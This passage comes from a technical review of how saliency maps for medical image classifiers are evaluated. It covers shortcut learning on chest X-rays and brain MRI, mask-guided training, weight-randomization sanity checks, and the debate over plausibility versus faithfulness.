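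### Shortcuts on chest X-rays

DeGrave and colleagues trained COVID-19 classifiers in the same way as several published ones. All the positive X-rays came from a collection of images from publications and websites, and nearly all the negative ones came from a single American hospital. Almost any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label.

The classifiers had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.992 on new X-rays from the same sources, but 0.76 on X-rays from other hospitals, which is about half as far above chance (0.5). The researchers tried simpler networks and stricter labels, but the gap remained.

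The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. To check whether the markers affected the model's output, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's log odds of COVID-19 for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, also changed the output.

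The swap cut the odds by a factor of about 280, but log odds of 4.37 still correspond to a probability of almost 99%. The classifier relied on the marker but would have made the same diagnosis without it. A perturbation test that recorded accuracy or confidence would have shown almost no change, so log odds are a better measure for a classifier this certain.

Some shortcuts lie close to the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) examines chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. Classifiers performed worse on two public collections when the researchers excluded images with drains. A drain is strong evidence that the patient has had a pneumothorax, but it doesn't help find one that no doctor has noticed yet. Since the tube may run through the area a radiologist would outline, a map that highlights the tube could score fairly well against the mask.

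### Whether a reader would notice

A doctor who sees a highlighted letter "R" knows that something is wrong, but other shortcuts have no location that a map could mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test whether one property of the images, such as sharpness, predicts the label. Sharpness and contrast both predicted the label in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. If a classifier relies on the sharpness of the lungs, a faithful map might highlight the lungs, as a doctor would expect.

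People may look directly at a shortcut and not recognize it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images, although human experts couldn't see any sign of race in them. The information is therefore available to a diagnostic classifier, but this doesn't show that any particular one uses it. The saliency map of a classifier that did would be hard to interpret.

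Finding a shortcut may require many maps, even if the shortcut is visible. According to *RoentMod* (2025), experts have to review large sets of maps by hand, which a developer can do but a doctor with one patient cannot.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether software could use the maps to warn of individual errors. Between 47% and 66% of the findings their two classifiers reported were false positives, depending on the hospital and the classifier. The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, then calculated the probability that a correct finding had a higher value than a wrong one. At the training hospital, this probability was 0.48 for the convolutional network and 0.52 for the transformer, where 0.50 is chance. The same calculation using the classifiers' own confidence gave 0.65 and 0.66.

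Adding the maps to an error detector based on confidence didn't help noticeably at any hospital. For the convolutional network, it made the detector worse at the Vietnamese hospitals. Findings whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong at the training hospital, but more likely to be correct in Vietnam. The researchers attribute much of the reversal to differences in which findings the classifier reported and how often each was wrong.

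Their measure counts evidence anywhere in the chest as plausible, so it can't detect a classifier that relies on a drain or on the sharpness of the lungs. A radiologist might notice more. The researchers didn't test this, but they cite a randomized study in which showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

### Tumour type without the tumour

Akter and colleagues took their brain scans from the public Cheng dataset, which has 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. According to *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026), 708 slices show a meningioma, 1,426 a glioma and 930 a pituitary tumour.

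Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, classified the tumours accurately without any information about the tumours themselves. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) They suggest that the bias arose when radiologists chose which slices to include. For example, the pituitary gland sits at the base of the brain, so a slice chosen to show a pituitary tumour also shows the base of the brain. A classifier could therefore identify the tumour type from the level of the slice.

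This cue is partly legitimate, because radiologists also use a tumour's location to identify it. But a patient's full scan includes slices at every level, whatever the tumour. A classifier that had learned only the level would label a slice through the base of the brain "pituitary tumour" even if the patient had a glioma elsewhere. Akter and colleagues kept all slices from each patient together when they divided the data, so a network can't classify test slices by recognising patients from the training data. This split doesn't remove the slice-selection bias, which affects the training and test patients alike.

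They used this dataset to test whether a training method that improves agreement with the mask also improves faithfulness. The method, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, doesn't use tumour masks. It relies on the idea that if someone flips a scan, its map should flip too. Let $g_j$ be the Grad-CAM map for the label that the network predicts for image $x_j$, and $T_j$ a random crop and possible flip. For image $i$ in a batch, the method adds this penalty to the usual classification loss:

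$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\!\left(\text{sim}\big(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\, g_i(T_i(x_i))\big)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\!\left(\text{sim}\big(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\, g_j(T_j(x_j))\big)/\tau\right)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity between two maps, and $\tau$, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the penalty responds to differences in similarity. The penalty is small when the transformed map of a scan resembles the map of the transformed scan more than it resembles the maps of other scans. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 with and without the penalty and averaged the results over five splits of the patients.

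| | Ordinary training | Consistency training | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% | Higher |
| Hit rate | 27.2% | 36.0% | Higher |
| Relevance mass | 11.2% | 18.0% | Higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Region removal | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

Both measures of agreement with the mask improved, but of the three perturbation scores, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion are smaller than the standard deviations across the five divisions, so they may be noise. The results support Akter and colleagues' conclusion that a gain in localization shouldn't count as a gain in faithfulness, but they don't show that the maps became less faithful. The study covers only one dataset, one network design, one saliency method and one random seed, and did not measure the consistency of the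 maps, which the training targeted.

The pituitary tumours show the largest difference between the two kinds of score. Both networks classified about 94% to 95% of them correctly, but the hit rate was 7.1% with ordinary training and 12.7% with consistency training. Yet the ordinary network's maps had a deletion score of 0.07 and a region-removal score of 0.91 for these tumours, the best of the three tumour types. The maps may have been faithful and the classifier may have used the level of the slice, but these scores do not establish either.

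But the insertion score for pituitary tumours was the worst of the three, at 0.43. The network may tend to label incomplete scans as something else. For meningiomas, the insertion score was 0.96 and the deletion score was 0.69, so the network stayed confident in that label even when much of the scan was missing. If "meningioma" is its default label for a damaged scan, both curves will be high for meningiomas and low for pituitary tumours, whatever the maps look like. A random ranking of the pixels for each tumour type would show how much of the pattern comes from this default, but the researchers did not include one.

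The default may also have changed during consistency training. The deletion score for meningiomas fell from 0.69 to 0.41 and the insertion score for gliomas rose from 0.81 to 0.92, which would be expected if the second network tended to label damaged scans as gliomas. If so, some of the changes in the overall perturbation scores could reflect a difference between the networks rather than between their maps.

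### Training the model to stay inside the mask

If a classifier learns to use printed markers because nothing in its training discourages it, developers could use expert masks to discourage it. They would need the masks only during training. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) reports that training guided by human annotations improves generalization to new kinds of data. But the generalization tests used synthetic faces and fake irises, and the chest X-ray test used images like those in training, so the paper provides little evidence about performance at new hospitals.

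Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested the idea on X-rays with deliberately misleading training data. One of their methods, GradMask, penalizes gradients outside the expert mask. For a classifier with two outputs, $y_0$ and $y_1$, the loss for an image $x$ is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \left\| \frac{\partial |y_0 - y_1|}{\partial x} \cdot (1 - m) \right\|_2$$

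where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $m$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This penalty can fail because a classifier can use a pixel even when its gradient there is small, as the example of $\min(x, 1)$ showed. A network could avoid the penalty by responding so strongly to a marker that slight changes in the marker's brightness no longer affect the output. The gradient map would look better, but the network would still use the marker.

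Another of their methods, ActDiff, shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalizes the network when its internal responses to the shuffled and intact images differ. This teaches the network to ignore large changes to the background, so the method acts more directly on what the network uses.

The researchers first tested the methods on synthetic images containing one or two crosses, with a box in a corner that revealed the label. They reversed the box's position in the test images. Ordinary training produced an AUC of zero because the network had learned only the box. The mask-guided methods made networks rely less on the box, and networks whose maps agreed better with the masks also generalized better.

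On real X-rays, this relationship disappeared. In one task, the networks had to detect enlarged hearts, and 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one of two sources. In another, they had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the positive training images were taken from one direction, either front to back or back to front. The test sets reversed both patterns, so a classifier that relied on the source or the view would do badly. The table shows the AUC on the test sets and the IoU between the masks and maps from Integrated Gradients.

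| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: IoU | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Only on images with a shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the saliency maps' agreement with the masks fell from an already very low level. GradMask slightly improved the agreement, but its network did no better than guessing. A developer who chose between these two networks by looking at the maps would probably choose the GradMask network, even though it classified less accurately.

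The results for enlarged hearts best support the objection that such training changes the map more than the model. An ordinary network trained without the misleading pattern had an AUC of 0.93 and an IoU of 0.42. GradMask raised the IoU above that level, to 0.50, but recovered only about a sixth of the lost AUC. However, the mask for this task was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, so the IoU measures whether the map avoids the edges, not whether it finds the heart. Differences between the two sources may also appear inside the circle, so the network could have switched from the edges to other signs of the source. In that case, both the map and the model would have changed.

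Mask-guided training can also hurt performance when there is no shortcut to remove. Without the misleading pattern, ActDiff reduced the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for enlarged hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia. GradMask had almost no effect on either.

Viviano and colleagues came to doubt that saliency maps can reveal whether a model has overfitted. Their results are good evidence against judging a classifier by how well its maps agree with a mask, but weaker evidence against the maps themselves, because a faithful map of a classifier that generalizes well may still mark areas outside the mask. The researchers also caution that they used small samples and extreme differences between training and test data.

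### Checking the model directly

When a map misses the lesion, researchers can find out whether the classifier or the map is responsible by changing the scan and recording the class score:

| Change to the scan | If the classifier uses evidence outside the mask | If it uses the lesion but the map doesn't show this |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the lesion with healthy-looking tissue | Little change | Large drop |
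| Keep the lesion and replace the background | Large drop | Little change |
| Replace only the area that the map marks outside the mask | Large drop | Little change |

If the map marks only part of a lesion, researchers can replace that part in one test and the rest of the lesion in another. If the classifier relies only on the marked part, its output should change in the first test but not in the second.

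Replacing whole regions of an image can expose a shortcut without any saliency map. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes an experiment by Haynes and colleagues in which some COVID-19 classifiers performed as well with the lungs covered. Those classifiers can't have needed the lungs, even if their saliency maps highlighted them.

Changing only one part of an image can mislead if two parts are each enough for the classifier's prediction, as when a mammogram shows two cancers. If either the lungs or a marker would be enough for a COVID-19 diagnosis, removing just one does not change the diagnosis, so both must be removed to show that the classifier used them.

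Removing the background can also create new evidence. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* examines the common practice of deleting everything outside the brain before training. This improved performance but led the network to rely more on brain volume, a well-established sign of Alzheimer's disease. A background test is therefore safer if it replaces the lesion's surroundings with realistic tissue from another scan rather than with black.

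Testing at another hospital can help show whether the evidence outside the mask is medically valid. A classifier should still work elsewhere if it uses swelling around a tumour, but not if it uses a local style of marker. Researchers should compare both how well the classifier ranks patients and its final diagnoses. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their convolutional network from its training hospital to Stanford, the share of edema cases it detected fell from 42% to under 1%, although its AUC for edema, which measures ranking, was still 0.83. The threshold for reporting edema had failed to transfer, so the drop in detection is weak evidence about whether the network used shortcuts.

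Good results at a second hospital don't rule out a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues point out that if COVID-19 is more common in one sex at both hospitals, a classifier that recognises a patient's sex from the X-ray can use it to improve its results at both. To detect this, researchers would have to compare patients of the same sex or balance the test set.

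## When a map matches the mask without reflecting the model

A high score against an expert mask can also mislead. Saliency methods use the scan as well as the classifier, and the scan alone contains much information about the lesion's location. A tumour may be brighter than its surroundings, have a sharp edge, or lie where such tumours usually occur. A map that picks up any of these features will tend to agree with the mask, even if the classifier has learned nothing.

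### Agreement without a trained classifier

Integrated Gradients with a black reference multiplies gradients by brightness, so bright pixels tend to get large values whatever the classifier's weights are. Suppose a linear classifier $f = \sum_i w_i x_i$ has weights drawn at random from a normal distribution around zero. Its plain gradient map consists of these weights, so the map is noise and has an ROC AUC of about 0.5 against any mask.

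Integrated Gradients gives each pixel the value $w_i x_i$ instead. If the lesion has a brightness of 0.9 and the background 0.1, a lesion pixel has the larger absolute value whenever its weight is more than a ninth the size of the background pixel's weight. This holds for 93% of pairs, so the ROC AUC is 0.93 for an untrained classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found the same effect in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. When they multiplied images by random vectors in place of gradients, the structure of the image dominated the result.

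Edges can appear in a map even without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues worked through a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU, and a sum over the whole image. Away from the image's border, the gradient at the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $w_{kl}$ are the filter's nine weights and $a$ is 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area the pattern of ones and zeros is the same around every pixel, so all the gradients are equal. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. The map therefore traces outlines even if the weights are random. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

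Segmentation and smoothing can further raise agreement with the mask. XRAI's segments come from the scan, so they can match a lesion's outline even if the classifier didn't use the lesion. Averaging can also make a grainy map match the mask much better.

A map can also match the mask because a finding usually appears in the same place. The heart lies in about the same place on most chest X-rays, so a single fixed dot would hit nearly every enlarged heart. This makes the 96% hit rate that Chapagai and colleagues measured for enlarged hearts less impressive.

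### The weight randomization test

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check on whether a map depends on what the classifier has learned:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers.
3. Compute the map of the same image again and measure how similar it is to the original.
4. Randomize the next layer down as well, and repeat until no learned weights remain.

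If the map hardly changes when layers of the trained network are randomized, it can't be much use for finding faults in that network. The test covered Inception v3, a convolutional network for photographs, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed and therefore passed. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, did not change however many layers were randomized. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

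Guided Backpropagation's maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Someone judging by eye would probably have approved of both the maps and the edge detector's output.

The results for Integrated Gradients were mixed. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomized the weights in several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation between absolute values stayed high. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost at once.

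"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of them. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those for a network trained on the true labels. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit. The medical equivalent would be a map that highlights the lesion for a classifier trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

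### How the similarity measure affects the result

The dispute over Integrated Gradients began with a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, which reported that networks with random weights produce maps similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent Integrated Gradients, defended it in *A Note about*.

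Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black, and with a black reference they all get a value of zero, whatever the network. Two maps with zeros in the same 80% of pixels and unrelated values elsewhere have a rank correlation of about 0.98. The air around a patient on a CT slice could inflate the correlation in the same way.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random. It fell no further because both maps were still multiplied by the brightness of the image. Multiplying the same images by pairs of random vectors gave a correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs of the map values and included the black pixels, the correlation dropped to zero.

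Their reply shows that the signed values depend on the weights. It is less reassuring about absolute values, which researchers often compare with expert masks, because the image alone would produce the remaining correlation of 0.4.

A different measure causes the opposite problem. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps patch by patch. It multiplies a factor for how close their average values are, which is at most 1, by a factor $s$ for how well their patterns match:

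$$s = \frac{2\,\text{cov}(A, B) + c}{\text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B) + c}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the values of the two maps in a patch, cov is the covariance between them, var is the variance of each, and $c$ is a small constant. Identical maps have an SSIM of 1. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero. With variances of 1 and a $c$ of 0.01, $s$ is 0.005, so the SSIM is almost zero and the method passes easily.

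In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) conclude that the randomization test can't separate sensitivity to the weights from noise in the map. The test therefore favours grainy gradient methods. They also ran an occlusion test on photographs, replacing the highest-ranked regions with blurred patches. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients in that test, although it does badly under randomization. It also beat both methods in the masking test on brain tumours.

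Several of these researchers had helped develop Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation, another method that the randomization test penalizes, so they had a personal interest in the question. But their argument about noise is mathematical and doesn't depend on which method one prefers.

### Structure that survives in a random network

A faithful map should change only as much as the network does. Binder and colleagues argue that randomizing the weights from the output downwards changes the network less than one would think. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on it, whatever the weights above them, so a faithful map must give that pixel a low value both before and after the randomization.

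Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose a randomized unit receives equal numbers of strong and weak responses, and the strong ones are ten times as large. When the strong responses add up to a positive contribution, the weak ones add up to at least as much only about 3% of the time.

Many networks, including the ResNets common in medical imaging, have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so the input still gets through when the layer is randomized. After a single layer of a ResNet-34 was randomized, the class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

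The argument about intact lower layers no longer applies once every layer is random, but Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images still matters. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a random network and a trained one may both respond mainly to the digit. The saliency maps for the two networks could then be similar and still reflect each network correctly.

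They designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to different features than a random one. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In the published examples, Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network, but both photographs for the random one. It had failed the original test, but it passed this one, performing as well as the plain gradient.

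Chest X-rays are somewhere between these cases. They contain many structures besides the lesion, but a large white opacity may also stand out to a random network. *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial notebook run in 2026, trained a simple network to detect pneumonia on children's X-rays. For one X-ray, the network's plain gradient map had a correlation of 0.04 with the map from a random network. When the notebook reset only the final classifying layers, the correlation was 0.34. The higher correlation fits the argument about intact lower layers, but it comes from only one image and a noisy saliency method.

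### Revised tests

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomization affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in two ways.

Their Smooth test averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison, and randomizes the network from the input upwards. Gradient methods looked worse with this change, as expected if the criticism about noise is right. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so the noise that averaging removes explains little of that gap.

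Their Efficient test compares the complexity of the two maps instead of their similarity. It sorts the values of each map into bins and calculates the entropy $H$ from the share $p_b$ of pixels in each bin:

$$q = \frac{H(\hat{S}) - H(S)}{H(S)}, \qquad H = -\sum_b p_b \ln p_b$$

$S$ is the map from the trained network, and $\hat{S}$ is the map from the fully random one. Suppose 90% of the trained map's pixels fall into one bin and 10% into another, while the random network's pixels spread evenly over four bins. The entropies are 0.33 and 1.39, so $q$ is about 3.3. A positive score counts in the method's favour because a random network should give a less orderly map.

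Using entropy avoids SSIM's problem with noise, but entropy doesn't depend on where the values are in the map. If the highlighted region moved from the lesion to the opposite lung, the map could keep the same distribution of values and score zero. None of the ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested was best on every task.

The 2018 procedure is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of transformer and takes the low similarity as a sign that the maps show what the model uses. Passing the test is not enough to support that conclusion, since random noise would also pass. The similarity was higher with ordinary correlation than with rank correlation, so the choice of measure affects the result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on how researchers draw the random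 weights.

### Eight methods on chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) combined the randomization test with expert masks. They trained Inception v3 classifiers on two public collections, one of 10,675 X-rays with outlines of each pneumothorax and one of 14,863 X-rays with boxes around pneumonia. The classifiers had test AUCs of 0.889 and 0.936.

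They compared the maps with an average mask, made by averaging all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation data. This mask is the same for every patient and uses neither the test scan nor the classifier. They also trained networks to localize the findings directly, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia. The table shows the average AUPRC.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
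|---|---|---|
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI, the best method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to localize | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI beat the average mask. For pneumothorax, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and both versions of Integrated Gradients were significantly worse than the average mask, while Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from it. For pneumonia, all seven scored lower. The average mask also had a higher ROC AUC than these seven methods in both collections. For pneumonia, its ROC AUC was 0.886, compared with 0.81 for Grad-CAM, a score that might have seemed good without this comparison.

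The higher AUPRC for pneumonia doesn't mean that the maps were better there, because pneumonia was marked with boxes, which are simpler shapes than outlines and cover more pixels. Arun and colleagues also think that Grad-CAM's smooth blobs suit boxes. Smoothness alone wasn't enough, since Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image came last in both collections.

The threshold for the randomization test was the average SSIM between 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network. A method passed if the SSIM between its original map and its map from the fully random network was below that average. The last column shows whether the trained or the untrained network's maps agreed better with the pneumonia boxes.

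| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM (threshold) | Pneumonia: SSIM (threshold) | Higher AUPRC for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.250 (0.239), fail | 0.173 (0.200), pass | Trained |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (0.314), fail | 0.253 (0.315), pass | Untrained |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 (0.239), fail | 0.230 (0.212), fail | No clear difference |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.567 (0.501), fail | 0.324 (0.600), pass | Untrained |
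| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (0.435), pass | 0.369 (0.542), pass | Trained |
| XRAI | 0.814 (0.631), fail | 0.723 (0.646), fail | Trained |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.355 (0.359), pass | 0.234 (0.299), pass | No clear difference |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (0.627), pass | 0.494 (0.564), pass | Trained |

XRAI agreed best with the masks but failed the randomization test in both collections. Its maps still agreed significantly better with the masks when they came from the trained network, so the weights did matter. Arun and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the failure shows invariance to the trained weights. A more modest reading is that much of an XRAI map comes from the segments, which stay the same when the weights change.

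SmoothGrad showed the opposite pattern for pneumonia, with maps that changed enough to pass the test but agreed less well with the boxes than the untrained network's maps did. Its agreement with the boxes is therefore poor evidence that the classifier had learned to use the lesion. The same is true of Integrated Gradients, where training made no detectable difference to the agreement.

Some methods passed or failed by margins too small to mean much. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed by 0.005 and Guided Backpropagation by 0.004, while the plain gradient failed by 0.011. Guided Backpropagation's pass also contradicts the original finding that its maps don't change. The method stayed above the threshold until the very last layers were random.

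Arun and colleagues also tested whether separately trained networks of the same design gave similar maps. XRAI was the most consistent method, with an SSIM of 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia. But faithful maps should differ if the networks learned different things, and maps can also be consistent because they reflect the scan. An edge detector would score a perfect 1 because its output depends only on the scan.

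All eight methods failed at least one criterion, and the researchers recommend using a detection or segmentation network if the aim is to locate a finding. This is good advice for locating a finding, but it doesn't help explain a classifier, because a U-Net's outline shows where the pneumothorax is, not what a separate classifier used to detect it.

### Controls for a mask-agreement score

A score against expert masks is much easier to interpret next to the scores of four controls on the same scans:

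| Control | How to make it | What a tie with the saliency method suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random map | Give each pixel a random value | The map contains little information about the lesion's position |
| Average mask | Average the expert masks from the training scans | The usual position of lesions could explain the agreement |
| Edge detector | Mark sharp changes in brightness on each scan | Visible outlines could explain the agreement |
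| Untrained network | Apply the same saliency method to the same network with random weights | The scan, the network's design or the saliency method could explain the agreement |

Researchers should process the controls the same way as the map. If they smooth the map or pool it over segments but don't do the same to the random values, any lead the map has will come partly from being less grainy. They should also compare scores scan by scan, because scores vary widely between patients. XRAI's AUPRC for pneumothorax was 0.08 higher than the average mask's, but its standard deviation was 0.24.

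Many medical classifiers, including those of Arun and colleagues, start from weights learned on photographs. An entirely random network lacks both this training and the training on scans. Yona and Greenfeld added a baseline network trained only on photographs, and medical researchers could do the same to find out what training on scans contributed.

A map that scores no better than a control isn't necessarily unfaithful. An untrained network may respond to a conspicuous tumour that the trained classifier also uses, and a faithful map of a classifier that relies on a printed marker could score below the average mask.

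Beating the random map, the average mask and the edge detector doesn't prove that a saliency map is faithful either, because none of these baselines involves the classifier. If a developer displayed a U-Net's outline as the "explanation" of every classifier, it would probably beat all three. Only comparing with the untrained network would reveal the substitution, because the outline would get exactly the same score with the classifier's weights randomized.

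## What each score supports in medical use

A developer checking a classifier, a radiologist searching for a lesion and a doctor weighing one diagnosis may all look at the same saliency map, but they need different evidence of its quality. In a 2025 report on a Dagstuhl seminar, Daly, Stumpf and Teso call for criteria and measurements suited to the specific use. The table lists, for each use, the evidence needed first and the alternative that the map must outperform.

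| Use | Evidence needed first | Alternative to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a classifier for shortcuts | Faithfulness | Replacing parts of the scan without using a map |
| Showing a reader where the disease is | Agreement with expert masks | A network trained to detect or outline the disease |
| Helping a doctor decide whether to trust one prediction | A measured effect on doctors' decisions | The prediction and its confidence without a map |

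### Auditing a classifier and locating disease

An auditor wants to know what the classifier used. If a perturbation test supports the saliency map, low agreement with the expert mask may show that the classifier relied on a shortcut, such as the printed "R" on COVID-19 X-rays. A developer who picked the saliency method with the best mask agreement might discard the one that showed the letter. According to the review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), researchers commonly present a few maps that look reasonable, possibly cherry-picked. An auditor needs to see the maps that look wrong, because a visible shortcut shows up in those.

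A map that only has to show a radiologist where to look doesn't need to be faithful. If it marks the pneumothorax, it is useful whatever the classifier relied on. Mask agreement is the right score for this purpose, but the fair comparison is with a network trained on outlines. Such a network beat every saliency method in the X-ray experiment by Arun and colleagues. Saliency maps are still useful where nobody has outlined enough scans to train such a network, because testing a map requires far fewer. *Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025), for example, tested maps on 65 retinal photographs and 40 cross-sectional retinal scans on which clinicians had marked the lesions.

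A reader also needs to know how much of a lesion the map misses, which relevance mass ignores. For pneumonia, Berens adds a score that divides by the area of the mask instead of the map's total:

$$\text{activation sensitivity} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} \max(S_i, 0)}{|G|}$$

If saliency values range from 0 to 1, a map that assigns 1 to a quarter of the lesion and 0 everywhere else has a relevance mass of 1 and an activation sensitivity of 0.25. A map that assigns 1 everywhere has an activation sensitivity of 1, so a reader needs both scores.

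### The dispute over plausibility

A doctor weighing a single diagnosis would naturally judge a map by whether it makes medical sense. Researchers disagree about whether developers should select maps by that standard.

*Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats plausibility as necessary for every purpose of an explanation. One reason, given in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), is that an explanation has to be intelligible to be useful, and plausibility helps people make sense of it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review, keeps plausibility as a criterion because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. In medicine, the main argument for plausibility is that it helps clinicians check a model's predictions. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically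 impactful?*, write that clinicians must be able to validate predictions against their clinical knowledge. For example, a doctor can't check a network by reading its weights, but she can see when a saliency map for pneumonia highlights a shoulder.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, agree that a plausible map raises trust in a prediction, but object that it does so whether or not the prediction is right. Suppose a classifier labels a high-grade glioma as lower-grade, and the map marks the tumour accurately. The doctor sees this and accepts the wrong grade. If developers select or tune saliency methods for plausibility, they produce more of these misleading maps. One convincing explanation of a wrong diagnosis may also destroy a doctor's trust in the whole system. In a review they cite, plausibility was still the most common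 criterion, used in 68 of 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation.

Jacovi and Goldberg object in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that plausibility serves persuasion, which supports this view. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) also warns about deception but treats both plausibility and faithfulness as desirable.

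Defenders of plausibility can reply that a faithful map nobody understands won't help a doctor either. Jin, Li and Hamarneh answer with the example of a classifier that recognizes a bee partly by the flowers around it. A heat map over the flowers is puzzling on its own, but a caption naming them makes the explanation clear, though still implausible. A caption such as "side marker" could do the same for a chest X-ray. This works only if the software names the feature correctly, which developers also have to test.

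Their claim that plausibility can't indicate faithfulness doesn't follow from the two being independent once the map is known. Both scores depend on the map, so they can still be correlated across maps, as IoU and insertion were in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. A better objection is that the strength of the correlation varies, and an expert mask can't show how strong it is for a new classifier.

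The two sides are partly discussing different uses of plausibility. A doctor who compares one map with her medical knowledge treats low plausibility as a warning. A developer who selects methods for high plausibility weakens that warning, because a method that marks the lesion on every scan gives no warning when the prediction is wrong. Jin, Li and Hamarneh themselves accept plausibility as an intermediate step, for example when developers test whether it tracks the correctness of predictions. This supports measuring plausibility separately for right and wrong predictions instead of maximizing it.

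### When a convincing map improves a decision

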